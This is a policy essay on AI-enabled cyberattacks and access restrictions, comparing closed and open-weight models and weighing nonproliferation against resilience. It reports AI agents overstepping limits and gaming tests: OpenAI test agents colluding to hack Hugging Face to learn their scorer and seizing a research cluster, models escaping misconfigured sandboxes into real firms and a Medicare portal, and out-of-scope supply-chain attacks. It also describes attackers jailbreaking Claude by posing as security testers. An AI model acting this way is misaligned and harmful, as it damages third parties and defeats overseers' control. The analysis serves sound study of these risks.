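Laboratory tests show what a model could do for an attacker, while records of real attacks show which models attackers choose. The records may also show whether damage rises after a stronger model becomes free to download. An attacker who keeps opening accounts with the developer of a closed model, despite the risk of a ban, presumably finds that model better or more convenient than the free ones. If damage stayed level after an open-weight model matched the closed one, access to the closed model was probably not what had been limiting attackers.

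### Misuse that nobody logs

Most public evidence comes from companies that sell closed models. They can search their logs for signs of an attack, ban the account and publish the case. Privately run open-weight models leave no such logs, as Saxe warned. A victim may notice the break-in but will rarely learn which model the attacker used.

Published cases can greatly overstate the share of attackers who use closed models. Suppose 100 attackers use closed models and another 100 use open-weight ones. If closed developers catch 40 of their attackers, and investigators identify an open-weight model in five cases, then 89% of the published cases will involve closed models, though only half of the attackers use them.

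Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. In 67.3% of them, the account holder had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Nobody can compile such a figure for privately run copies of GLM-5.3. A commenter on Saxe's June article was surprised that attackers used Claude Code so much more than DeepSeek's open-weight V4 models, and guessed that large models were too hard to run privately. That is plausible, but the published cases would suggest a preference for Claude Code even if attackers used both equally.

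Companies that investigate computer break-ins have a less one-sided view, because victims hire them regardless of which model the attacker used. Google owns one of these companies, Mandiant, so Google's threat reports cover more than the misuse of its own Gemini models. But even Mandiant can identify the model only if the attacker left a trace of it.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

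The best-known case is an operation that Anthropic noticed in mid-September 2025 and disclosed in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic labelled the attackers GTG-1002 and said with high confidence that the Chinese state was behind them. Independent agencies had not confirmed this, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called it "unfounded speculation", according to Fox Business's *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*.

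The attackers got Claude Code to cooperate by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. The agent then identified valuable databases, exploited weaknesses, collected passwords, created backdoors and copied data out. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a few high-level decisions. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

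According to Anthropic's full report, the operation relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and used very little custom malware. Those tools were free before the attack and still are. Claude mainly supplied labour, working through many steps on many targets without a team of hackers to carry them out.

The case doesn't show how much of that work another model could have done, because nobody has published a rerun of the same scaffold with an open-weight model. The attackers also used a commercially available product. The scaffold itself is no longer hard to get. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that free packages such as PentAGI now reproduce much of it.

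### Models on general sale

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The hackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. Either the safeguards on Fable and Mythos kept attackers away, or attackers were doing well enough without those models.

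Attackers using AI have been able to cause serious damage. An affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, then collected sign-in tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. A Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products detected its malware and rewrite the malware until it was no longer detected. A lone French-speaking activist stole about 140,000 records, some of which listed people's political opinions.

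Anthropic says it selected these cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate how often such attacks succeed. They also aren't evidence that a weak model is enough, because Opus was the company's best generally available model for part of the period.

Many criminals don't seem to need the exploit-building ability that set Mythos Preview apart. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen passwords, tokens or keys, and an attacker who can sign in doesn't need to build an exploit at that step.

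When attackers did want exploits, generally available models were sometimes enough. Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who had Claude look for flaws in network equipment around the clock. One of their automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month, and the group built working exploits for several families of equipment. Generally available Claude models had done poorly against Firefox and Windows in Anthropic's tests, so the network equipment was probably an easier target.

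### How attackers get access

Attackers want closed models enough to steal access to them. The ShinyHunters affiliates broke into companies and took their API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. They used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The French-speaking activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. A stolen key saves the attacker money and makes the activity look like the customer's. This weakens Saxe's argument a little, because a closed developer's logs deter an attacker less when they point to somebody else.

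Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google's analysts count the cost of premium models and computing among the main barriers for attackers. Stolen credentials reduce that cost, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a group that collects AI credentials and sells them to other criminals. The developer can still cancel a stolen key once someone notices the theft.

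Some attackers treat closed models as interchangeable. Help Net Security's summary of Google's September report describes a China-linked espionage group that used a switching program to send its requests to Claude, Gemini or Codex. Losing access to any one of these would probably have disrupted the group's work very little.

At least one group wanted a better model than those on sale. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking gang that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, all without success. This is some of the clearest field evidence that criminals value frontier access and that a developer can deny it. However, Interconnects notes that a group on the chat service Discord got into Anthropic's Mythos Preview while it was still open only to selected organisations.

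Evidence of attackers using open-weight models is much thinner. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that about a week after GLM-5.2's release in June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past its safeguards. He added that much of the AI-written malware and exploit code researchers were finding in real attacks wasn't very good.

Official warnings rarely help to show which model attackers chose. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep such abilities from malicious users. In July Microsoft described some of the Russian group's methods, including its attacks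 through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic could also describe what the AI had done, because the group had used Claude.

### From September to November

In a report on 8 September, Google's analysts said they had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, reported that they now had. A program called exploit_agent finds flaws and exploits them with no person directing each step, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that Google linked the program to activity against French websites, mainly in media, entertainment and education.

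GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August, within the July to September period that the November report covers, but this overlap does not show that exploit_agent used the model. The program uses several AI models together, so even finding GLM-5.3 among them would not show that the program depended on it. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said attackers were mostly still going after known, unfixed flaws, only faster and at much greater scale. If so, the added risk comes largely from the number of attempts, which a cheap model can raise as well as an expensive one.

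### Lambert's claim about an open-weight Mythos

GLM-5.3's release was a kind of natural experiment, because it made roughly the exploit-building ability that Anthropic had restricted in April free to download.

In early October, Lambert argued that people who feared open-weight models had "effectively been making a falsifiable prediction" that these models would cripple computer systems on an unprecedented scale. He thought this prediction was set to be wrong. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He also wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, "the world would have been more or less fine". He expected that there would have been more security incidents, but that they would have looked like an acceleration of existing trends.

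It is less clear whether anyone had made such a prediction. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) collected statements from April that he considered exaggerated. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that the fallout "could be severe" if such abilities spread. Neither statement gives a date or an amount of damage, and both are about what could happen, so a quiet month doesn't refute them.

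Even a year with few attacks after August would be only limited evidence of what would have happened if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. Glasswing's partners had been finding and fixing flaws since April, so attackers with GLM-5.3 faced somewhat better-defended software than attackers with a leaked Mythos Preview would have. GLM-5.3 also seems weaker at long attacks. But free attack scaffolds had become more common by August, which would make a release then more dangerous than one in April.

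A month is also a short time for harm to become visible, since attackers have to obtain chips, adapt a scaffold and choose targets, and victims of espionage may not discover it for a long time. The absence of a visible disaster by early October was good evidence against immediate collapse but weak evidence about slower harms.

### Five disclosures in one week

Between 16 and 23 October, five serious security problems became public, and commentators began calling the month "Black October". The most alarming was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind around 70% of websites. They could let an outsider run code on a server without signing in. PHP's maintainers rated both 9.2 out of 10 for severity, according to GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

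Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* followed up each case. Its findings, in the table below, show how far a disclosed flaw can be from causing actual damage. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is separate from CAISI, keeps the official list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

| Problem | Repair or containment | Known consequences by early November |
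|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | 21 October | Widespread attempts; attackers took full control of 24 firewalls |
| Brotli, a widely used decompression program | 21 October | On CISA's list; few public details of successful attacks |
| Plex Media Server, four flaws | Early August | Attackers installed cryptocurrency miners and other malware on an unknown number of servers |
| GitLab, a flaw rated 10 out of 10 | 21 October | No public report of exploitation |
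| Eight weak keys at eMudhra, which vouches for websites' identities | 17 October | No confirmed misuse |

The number of attempted attacks is a poor measure of harm. Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of PHP2Shell attempts within 45 minutes of disclosure and hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to a Russian-language digest, CNews' *Positive Technologies представила ноябрьский дайджест трендовых уязвимостей* (2026). But an exploit built for one server usually fails on another because their memory is arranged differently. Wiz, Google's security company, had not seen a complete PHP2Shell attack succeed in its own data. In the Brotli case, researchers replayed an attack they had recorded, and the final stage failed in all 50 attempts.

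The 24 firewalls are the clearest confirmed damage from PHP2Shell. They were in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and two belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The attackers combined PHP2Shell with a second flaw, in Linux, to take full control. Dream Research, which reported the campaign, found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' servers but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. The research team at Palo Alto Networks, which makes the firewalls, verified the tools and the results. In November the security company Check Point reported further PHP2Shell attacks on organisations in several countries, according to CNews.

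### Lambert's revision

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, a 25 October podcast with Florian Brand, Lambert (2026) asked whether the two of them had been wrong about open-weight models and security. In a fuller answer on 30 October, he largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it", and he stressed that he was no security expert.

He mainly took back the word "fine". He wrote that he should have defined it more precisely, because the software industry now faces an expensive, forced change in how it works. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had described a period of instability without predicting collapse. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing, and so far he had seen only the extra work.

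By then hackers were suspected of a far larger theft, of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which had paused withdrawals on 29 October. Lambert did not treat this as a test of his claim, because the industry has a long history of large thefts. That seems reasonable until somebody establishes how the attackers got in and whether a model helped them.

### Four explanations for October

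A good explanation for the disclosure of PHP2Shell is that defenders had strong models and searched for flaws themselves. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that two groups of security researchers found the flaws. Calif used OpenAI's frontier models under an OpenAI programme for repairing software, and Wiz used models built in-house. People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack might be possible, but nobody could produce one that worked. That explanation fits Saxe's view, in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, that AI has so far favoured defenders.

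Their success also helped attackers. Details of the PHP exploit leaked well before the repair was ready, and on the day of the leak OpenAI announced that it had found critical flaws in PHP. Cloudflare's chief executive said attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions after it. Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the official disclosure, and Amazon could not tell how the attacker had got the details so early. They may have come from the leak, or the attacker may have found the flaw independently.

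Attackers may have used closed models too. Hacktron measured how long different models took to adapt the PHP exploit to a new target. Frontier models took hours, and the open-weight models it tested never succeeded. For an attacker without the skill to do this by hand, frontier access may therefore have been the bottleneck in October, and stolen keys were one way to get it. But a skilled person could do the work without AI, even at the scale of 24 compromised firewalls.

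The main reasons to suspect that attackers used open-weight models are timing and ability. GLM-5.3 had been out for seven weeks, and Ament and colleagues had shown that it could turn Firefox's published fixes into working attacks. But no public evidence links it to the PHP, Plex or Brotli attacks. Hacktron's result makes an open-weight model somewhat less likely in the PHP case, though a better scaffold might have changed that result, and Hacktron expects the gap to narrow.

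Finally, October may partly have been an ordinary bad month. Serious flaws sometimes come out close together by chance, and a memorable name makes people group events that have little in common. The Plex flaw counts as an October event only because a researcher published a description of it on 16 October. Attacks began about a day later, but Plex had released a fix in early August, so the bottleneck was getting owners to install the update.

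Lambert points to a steep rise in reported vulnerabilities over time, which chance doesn't easily explain. But people report more flaws whenever they search harder, whatever attackers are doing. Both Lambert and his opponents would have expected more disclosures as models improved, so October's disclosures do little to show who is right. A rise in successful attacks and larger losses would be much better evidence.

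It seems most likely that defenders with frontier models caused much of the October news and that opportunists then attacked whatever had become public. We still don't know how much AI helped the opportunists or which models they used.

### Finding out which model an attacker used

The PHP2Shell exploit is distinctive, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could search their logs for anyone who asked a model to adapt it, and compare the times with the attacks on the firewalls. A match would identify the closed model the attacker used, even if the account or key was stolen. If none of them found a match, that would suggest an open-weight model or a human expert, though the search could miss disguised requests.

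Open-weight models can leave evidence on the attackers' own machines, such as model files, settings that name the model, or an agent's saved notes. Attackers sometimes expose this kind of evidence by mistake. According to Help Net Security, Google found an exposed server holding an automated system's instructions and notes, along with more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets. If the attacker rented computing power instead, the hosting company may have records.

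Even a confirmed GLM-5.3 attack would not show whether the release added to the harm, because the attacker might have done as well with a stolen Claude key. Finding out would require firms like Mandiant to publish how many successful intrusions they investigate each month, how much damage each one did, and which model was involved wherever they can tell. If open-weight cases rose after August while closed-model cases fell by the same number, attackers probably just switched tools. A rise in open-weight cases without that fall would suggest that the release added attacks, particularly if the new attackers had no record of using closed models.

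## Incidents that began inside frontier developers

In several incidents in 2026, models that AI developers were running themselves, often in security tests, broke into other organisations' computers, although nobody had decided to attack anyone. These cases are relevant to the second claim of the concentrated view, that a frontier model can do harm without any outside user. While preparing GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, OpenAI treated malicious users and unauthorised action by the model as separate routes to severe harm. It said it had to guard against both during development as well as before release.

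### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran the exploit-building test ExploitGym on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not intend to release. It started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

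Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) arrived at these counts after six days at OpenAI and reported them in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, and could remove confidential details from their report. The counts are approximate because the three relied on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to do much of the reading of over a thousand long transcripts.

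Many of the attacking agents were stuck on tasks that had no solution. They could already produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They were wrong about the scorer, and the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents obtained limited private data and credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered anything it offers to the public, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents*. The agents then took full control of one of OpenAI's own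 research clusters. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start shutting down the test runs. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, a week after the attack there.

*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, who objected to headlines calling the agent rogue. He thought it had done what it was asked to do, by cheating. Although the motive made little difference to Hugging Face, his description of it seems fair. Some agents, however, joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their task.

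### Tests left connected to the internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that models in six of those runs had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

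| Model | What it reached | Known damage |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target | Took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of company data |
| Mythos 5 | 15 computers that ran a malicious software package it had put online for about an hour | Took a security company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems |
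| Unreleased research model | One company's web application | Broke in, then stopped after concluding that the target was real |

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Meta and Google have acknowledged similar incidents, which they also traced to misconfigured tests. Tom's Guide reports that Meta's model, which the press identified as Muse Spark 1.1, exploited a flaw in an outside service and changed another company's internal systems. Meta has not said what the model changed.

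In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent assigned to research public healthcare spending broke into the government's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June and reached three other government systems, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*. The agent opened some files that were not public. The portal holds aggregate statistics, and individual claims and payments are stored elsewhere. OpenAI took almost three months to tell the Australian government. By late September it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them, in some cases only by leaving messages on public wiki pages.

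AISI, a government tester that does not develop models, also had an incident. It ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in total, and some of the models acted against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and the programmer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. AISI took it more seriously, calling it a sign of "a shift in the risk landscape" because agents that nobody was deliberately misusing had caused harm in a research setting (statement summarised in MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts*, 2026).

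### How much depended on the model

Keeping a model from the public did not protect the organisations in these cases. OpenAI never meant to sell the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic let only vetted organisations use Mythos 5. Both developers had relaxed their safeguards because the tests were meant to measure everything the models could do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what its models did. A badly isolated test could therefore be more dangerous to a company with a weak password than a paying customer using the same model.

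OpenAI later scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that the model didn't stay within the scope of its tasks well enough. The decision keeps an unreliable agent from customers, but the risk from OpenAI's own use of the model still depends on how well the company contains it.

It is much less clear that such incidents require a frontier model. Anthropic's models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. Cutting the internet connection would have prevented all three break-ins, whichever model Anthropic was testing. Anthropic and Meta had both hired Irregular, the company that later tested GLM-5.3, so their incidents may partly reflect the same weakness in Irregular's set-up.

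The Hugging Face attack took more skill, since the agents found and combined several previously unknown flaws. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder, said the attack's sophistication had made the company suspect a frontier developer. But Matt Suiche, an engineer at the AI security company Tolmo, told Reuters that technology available well outside frontier developers could do the same. He said his company already had such results and did not "even have to use the latest models" (Satter, 2026, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*). Suiche spoke about a month before Wijk and colleagues reported how many agents had taken part, and a remark to a journalist is much weaker evidence than a published test.

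Computing power may also have been a bottleneck. The agents shared their discoveries, and OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to agents that did an exceptionally large amount of reasoning. Even if GLM-5.3 were good enough, someone running it on eight chips would have far less computing power.

AISI's incident comes closest to a substitution test, because seven models ran in the same research environment. According to Willison, most of the reported actions came from Mythos 5 and a few from GPT-5.6 Sol. If the models had similar numbers of runs, internet access alone doesn't explain that pattern. But the 122 runs average only about 17 per model, and a fair test of whether such actions require a frontier model would have to include a strong open-weight model such as GLM-5.3.

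### Do newer models stray more often?

In September AISI published a more controlled comparison of three OpenAI models, run in a simulation with no access to live systems. AISI counted how often each model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, against targets outside the scope of its task. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

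Completing an attack takes both willingness and skill, so a model that tried and failed would have counted as a zero. But skill can't fully explain the difference, because AISI also found that Astra took several kinds of unsanctioned action more often than the other two models. Unlike the older models, which never asked for permission, Astra often asked first. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to specify exactly what was in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

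AISI had switched off the filters that would normally block such attacks. In its view, the main limitation is that a model may detect signs of a simulation and behave differently. This could bias the result either way, because a model might attack more freely if it thinks nobody can be hurt, or behave better if it suspects a test.

OpenAI got the opposite result in one of its own tests, where Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. That may be because Astra respects a clearly defined target but strays more when the limits are vague. In July, AISI had found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes on its hacking tests, by taking actions that were out of scope or explicitly prohibited. Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, Axios' *AI's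 alarming new skill* (2026) reports. Sol has therefore strayed in 6.3%, 12.6% or 48% of cases, depending on the test and on what counted as straying. None of these figures is a good estimate of its rate in ordinary use.

The three Anthropic incidents are also inconclusive. Only the newest model recognised that its target was real and stopped, which could suggest improvement, but Anthropic warns that these were isolated events, not a controlled comparison.

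There is better evidence that a model's lapses could do more damage as its abilities grow. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with much stronger defences than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. No security team was defending the network, some standard protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Even so, an Astra model that strayed out of a test could probably get into networks that would have stopped Sol. If it strayed half as often as Sol but was three times as likely to break in when it did, the expected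 number of break-ins would be 50% higher.

### Accidents with open-weight agents

This kind of harm will have dispersed once open-weight agents run by ordinary users cause comparable incidents. A clear case would be a user giving GLM-5.3 a routine research task and later discovering that it broke into a government website to finish it. OpenAI expects open-source models to have the necessary abilities "soon". In a milder case that has already happened, Kimi K3 searched the internet for test solutions.

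A low rate of accidents could still add up across many users. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs involved break-ins, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million agent runs a day would produce about 43 break-ins. The rate for everyday work should be far lower, because Anthropic's models had been told to break into something, but in the Medicare incident an ordinary task also ended in a break-in.

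Accidents with open-weight agents would be hard to count. Anthropic found its incidents only by searching its own records, after the victims had missed them. Private users may keep no records, never check the ones they have, or prefer not to report what they find. Someone who planned an attack could also claim that the agent had acted on its own. The lack of well-known accidents is therefore weak evidence that they don't happen.

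AISI could get a better answer by running its supply-chain simulation with GLM-5.3 as an ordinary user would, with the model's trained refusals in place. Irregular may already have relevant data. If it tested any open-weight models in the environments that were accidentally online, it could check the transcripts to see whether those models also attacked real targets.

### Stolen weights

Theft could disperse a restricted model much faster than competitors can catch up, because anyone who copies a closed model's weights can use it as if it were open-weight. Hackers also steal AI access tokens, as Arghire (2026) reports in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, but a developer can cancel those.

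Stealing and using the weights of a very large model would take considerable resources. If Lambert's guess at the size of Mythos is right, the weights would fill about 8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. The thief would have to copy all of that out unnoticed and then find enough high-end chips to run the model. Those requirements favour states and rich criminal groups. If a state stole the model and kept it to itself, only one more actor would have it, and most criminals would be no better off. But if the thief published the weights, anyone who could pay for the chips could run the model.

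Stealing a model also gives only a temporary advantage. Someone who had copied Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it would have had less than five months before GLM-5.3 offered roughly the same exploit-building ability for free. Theft therefore matters most just after a large jump in frontier capabilities, and for abilities that open-weight models are slow to match, such as long attacks on whole networks.

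An AI agent might steal a model's weights. Anthropic says that none of its models copied itself out during the three incidents. OpenAI's agents did take control of a research cluster, which ran the virtual machines for its experiments. Controlling those machines is not the same as reaching the weights, but a human thief would start from that kind of access. AISI's Zero Energy network imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the models had to take control of its research systems. The result suggests that a frontier model could help an outsider steal another frontier model, at least from a company without an alert security team.

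After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model responsible and tightened access to model weights generally. It also isolated Astra more strictly and encrypted its checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Encryption makes a stolen file useless without the key, but it offers less protection against a human or AI intruder who already controls the machines running the model.

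## What each view implies for restricting access

Limiting a model's release, vetting its users and securing its weights all keep attackers from using that model. This can prevent a harm when access to the model is the bottleneck. If the bottleneck is something else, different controls are needed.

| Where the bottleneck lies | Controls that address it | How they can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | Limited release, vetted users, security of weights | Someone steals access, or an open-weight model catches up |
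| A frontier model for now, with open-weight models close behind | The same controls for a limited time, while defenders repair software | Time runs out before the repairs reach users |
| Any capable model, or the skill to use one | Faster patching, monitoring, plans for recovery | Many organisations have to act, and some can't |
| A step outside AI | Controls on that step, such as screening DNA orders | Attackers find a way around the step |

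Much of the policy dispute is about which row of the table a harm belongs in and how long it will stay there. The table covers only harms that somebody intends, so it leaves out cases where a model breaks out of its developer's own tests. The remedy for those is better containment by the developer.

### Nonproliferation and adaptation buffers

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep catastrophic capabilities away from terrorists by controlling chips, weights and AI services. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner agrees with them that advanced AI could help terrorists cause mass deaths, that some would try, and that nobody can reliably stop them now. But she thinks a serious attempt to prevent access indefinitely would fail and do a lot of damage to freedom.

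Toner's argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of target. A frontier target is whichever models are the most capable at the time, and these need enormous computing clusters that governments can find and watch. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid. The cost of reaching that level keeps falling, so the number of people and machines to control keeps growing. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

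Preventing misuse means controlling a fixed capability, which widely available models eventually gain after frontier models do. Toner therefore suggests treating the time before they catch up as an "adaptation buffer", when society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Many of the preparations she lists don't involve AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for disease outbreaks and planning how to recover from a major cyberattack. She would lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of new capabilities, and by forecasting dangerous ones earlier so that preparations can start sooner.

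Toner and her opponents may disagree less than they appear to. When she presses advocates of nonproliferation, she often finds that they want to delay open releases by only a year or two, and that they worry at least as much about AI systems escaping human control as about misuse. She says her argument doesn't apply to loss of control, because societies have long experience adapting to misused technology but none adapting to machines more capable than people.

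She also admits that the buffer may be too short. She wrote that abilities that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming computer only a couple of years later. In hacking, open-weight models have recently trailed frontier models by about four to seven months, though the best of them need more than a gaming computer. This short lag supports her view that permanent control won't work, but leaves less time for the preparations she recommends.

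Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that engineered pathogens and attacks on old infrastructure don't leave enough time to adapt. This is a good reason to want permanent control of those capabilities, but it doesn't show that such control is possible.

### A single chokepoint

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University make the related argument, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One advance that made models much cheaper to train could defeat it, and the damage would be greater if society had neglected its other defences. Nuclear controls worked partly because nuclear weapons are hard to build without enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan see no physical equivalent in AI, while Hendrycks and colleagues think chips fill that role. Chips may still be a workable chokepoint for training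 the next frontier model, but a poor one for stopping attackers from running GLM-5.3, which needs only about eight.

Kapoor and Narayanan also ask how far enforcement would go. A government that took nonproliferation seriously would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps paid access to capable closed ones. They want supporters of nonproliferation to say in advance whether they would accept such restrictions, or limits on researchers' movement.

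Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience rather than restrictions. They point out that for years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws at a scale no person could match. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, so the tools became a standard part of defence. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because GLM-5.3 can also do much of the work of turning a flaw into an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the transition may be rough, as it was when teenagers brought down major websites in the early years of the internet. They expect hospitals, schools and power grids to be at real risk, and grant that restrictions might help in the short run.

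They explain convincingly why governments neglect resilience. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas the executive branch can restrict an AI company on its own authority. But this difficulty also weakens their proposal, because the theoretical advantages of resilience won't protect hospitals if a government can't organise better security for them.

The objection to single chokepoints also applies to some resilience measures. For example, a country that relied on DNA screening alone would be exposed if attackers found a way around it.

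### Reducing harm after a capability has spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes controls on which capabilities exist and who gets them from adaptation, which reduces the harm from capabilities that have already spread. Adaptation can make misuse harder or riskier to attempt (avoidance), less likely to succeed (defence), or less damaging when it succeeds (remedy). The paper gives the example of a phishing email meant to steal an arms manufacturer's files. The company could hide its employees' contact details, train them to recognise such emails, and keep some false documents on its servers so that a thief can't trust the stolen files.

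These measures act on the factors in Murray and colleagues' formula for expected harm. Avoidance lowers the number of attackers or attempts, defence lowers the chance of success, and remedy lowers the damage. Because the factors multiply, several modest improvements can have a large combined effect. For example, if attempts, the success rate and the damage each fell by 30%, expected harm would fall by 66% (1 − 0.7³), whichever model attackers used. In the earlier invented attack, denying attackers the frontier model removed only 26% of the risk once the open-weight model nearly matched it.

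Nobody has shown that 30% is achievable at each stage for any particular harm. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restrictions, much as climate policy combines cutting emissions with preparing for a warmer world. They think restrictions will become less practical as more developers become able to build capable models.

### What a head start is worth

A temporary restriction is useful to the extent that defenders do something with the time. As an illustration, suppose they repair a constant share *r* of the remaining flaws each month. After *t* months,

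share of flaws closed = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ

If *r* is 15%, then after two months 28% of the flaws are closed, and after five months 56% are. Five months is roughly the time between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

| Share repaired each month (illustrative) | Two weeks | Two months | Five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 6% | 14% |
| 15% | 7% | 28% | 56% |
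| 30% | 15% | 51% | 83% |

Doubling the repair rate to 30% makes two months almost as useful as five months at the original rate. A government could therefore get much the same protection by paying for more repairs as by delaying a model, and the extra repair capacity would outlast the delay.

The share of attacks prevented can be much smaller or larger than the share of flaws closed. If defenders close 56% of flaws at random, an attacker who can get in through any one of ten flaws will still find at least one open more than 99% of the time. An attacker who must chain two particular flaws will find both open only about 20% of the time. A head start should therefore help defenders more with software that has several layers of protection, such as a modern browser, than with a system that any single flaw can open.

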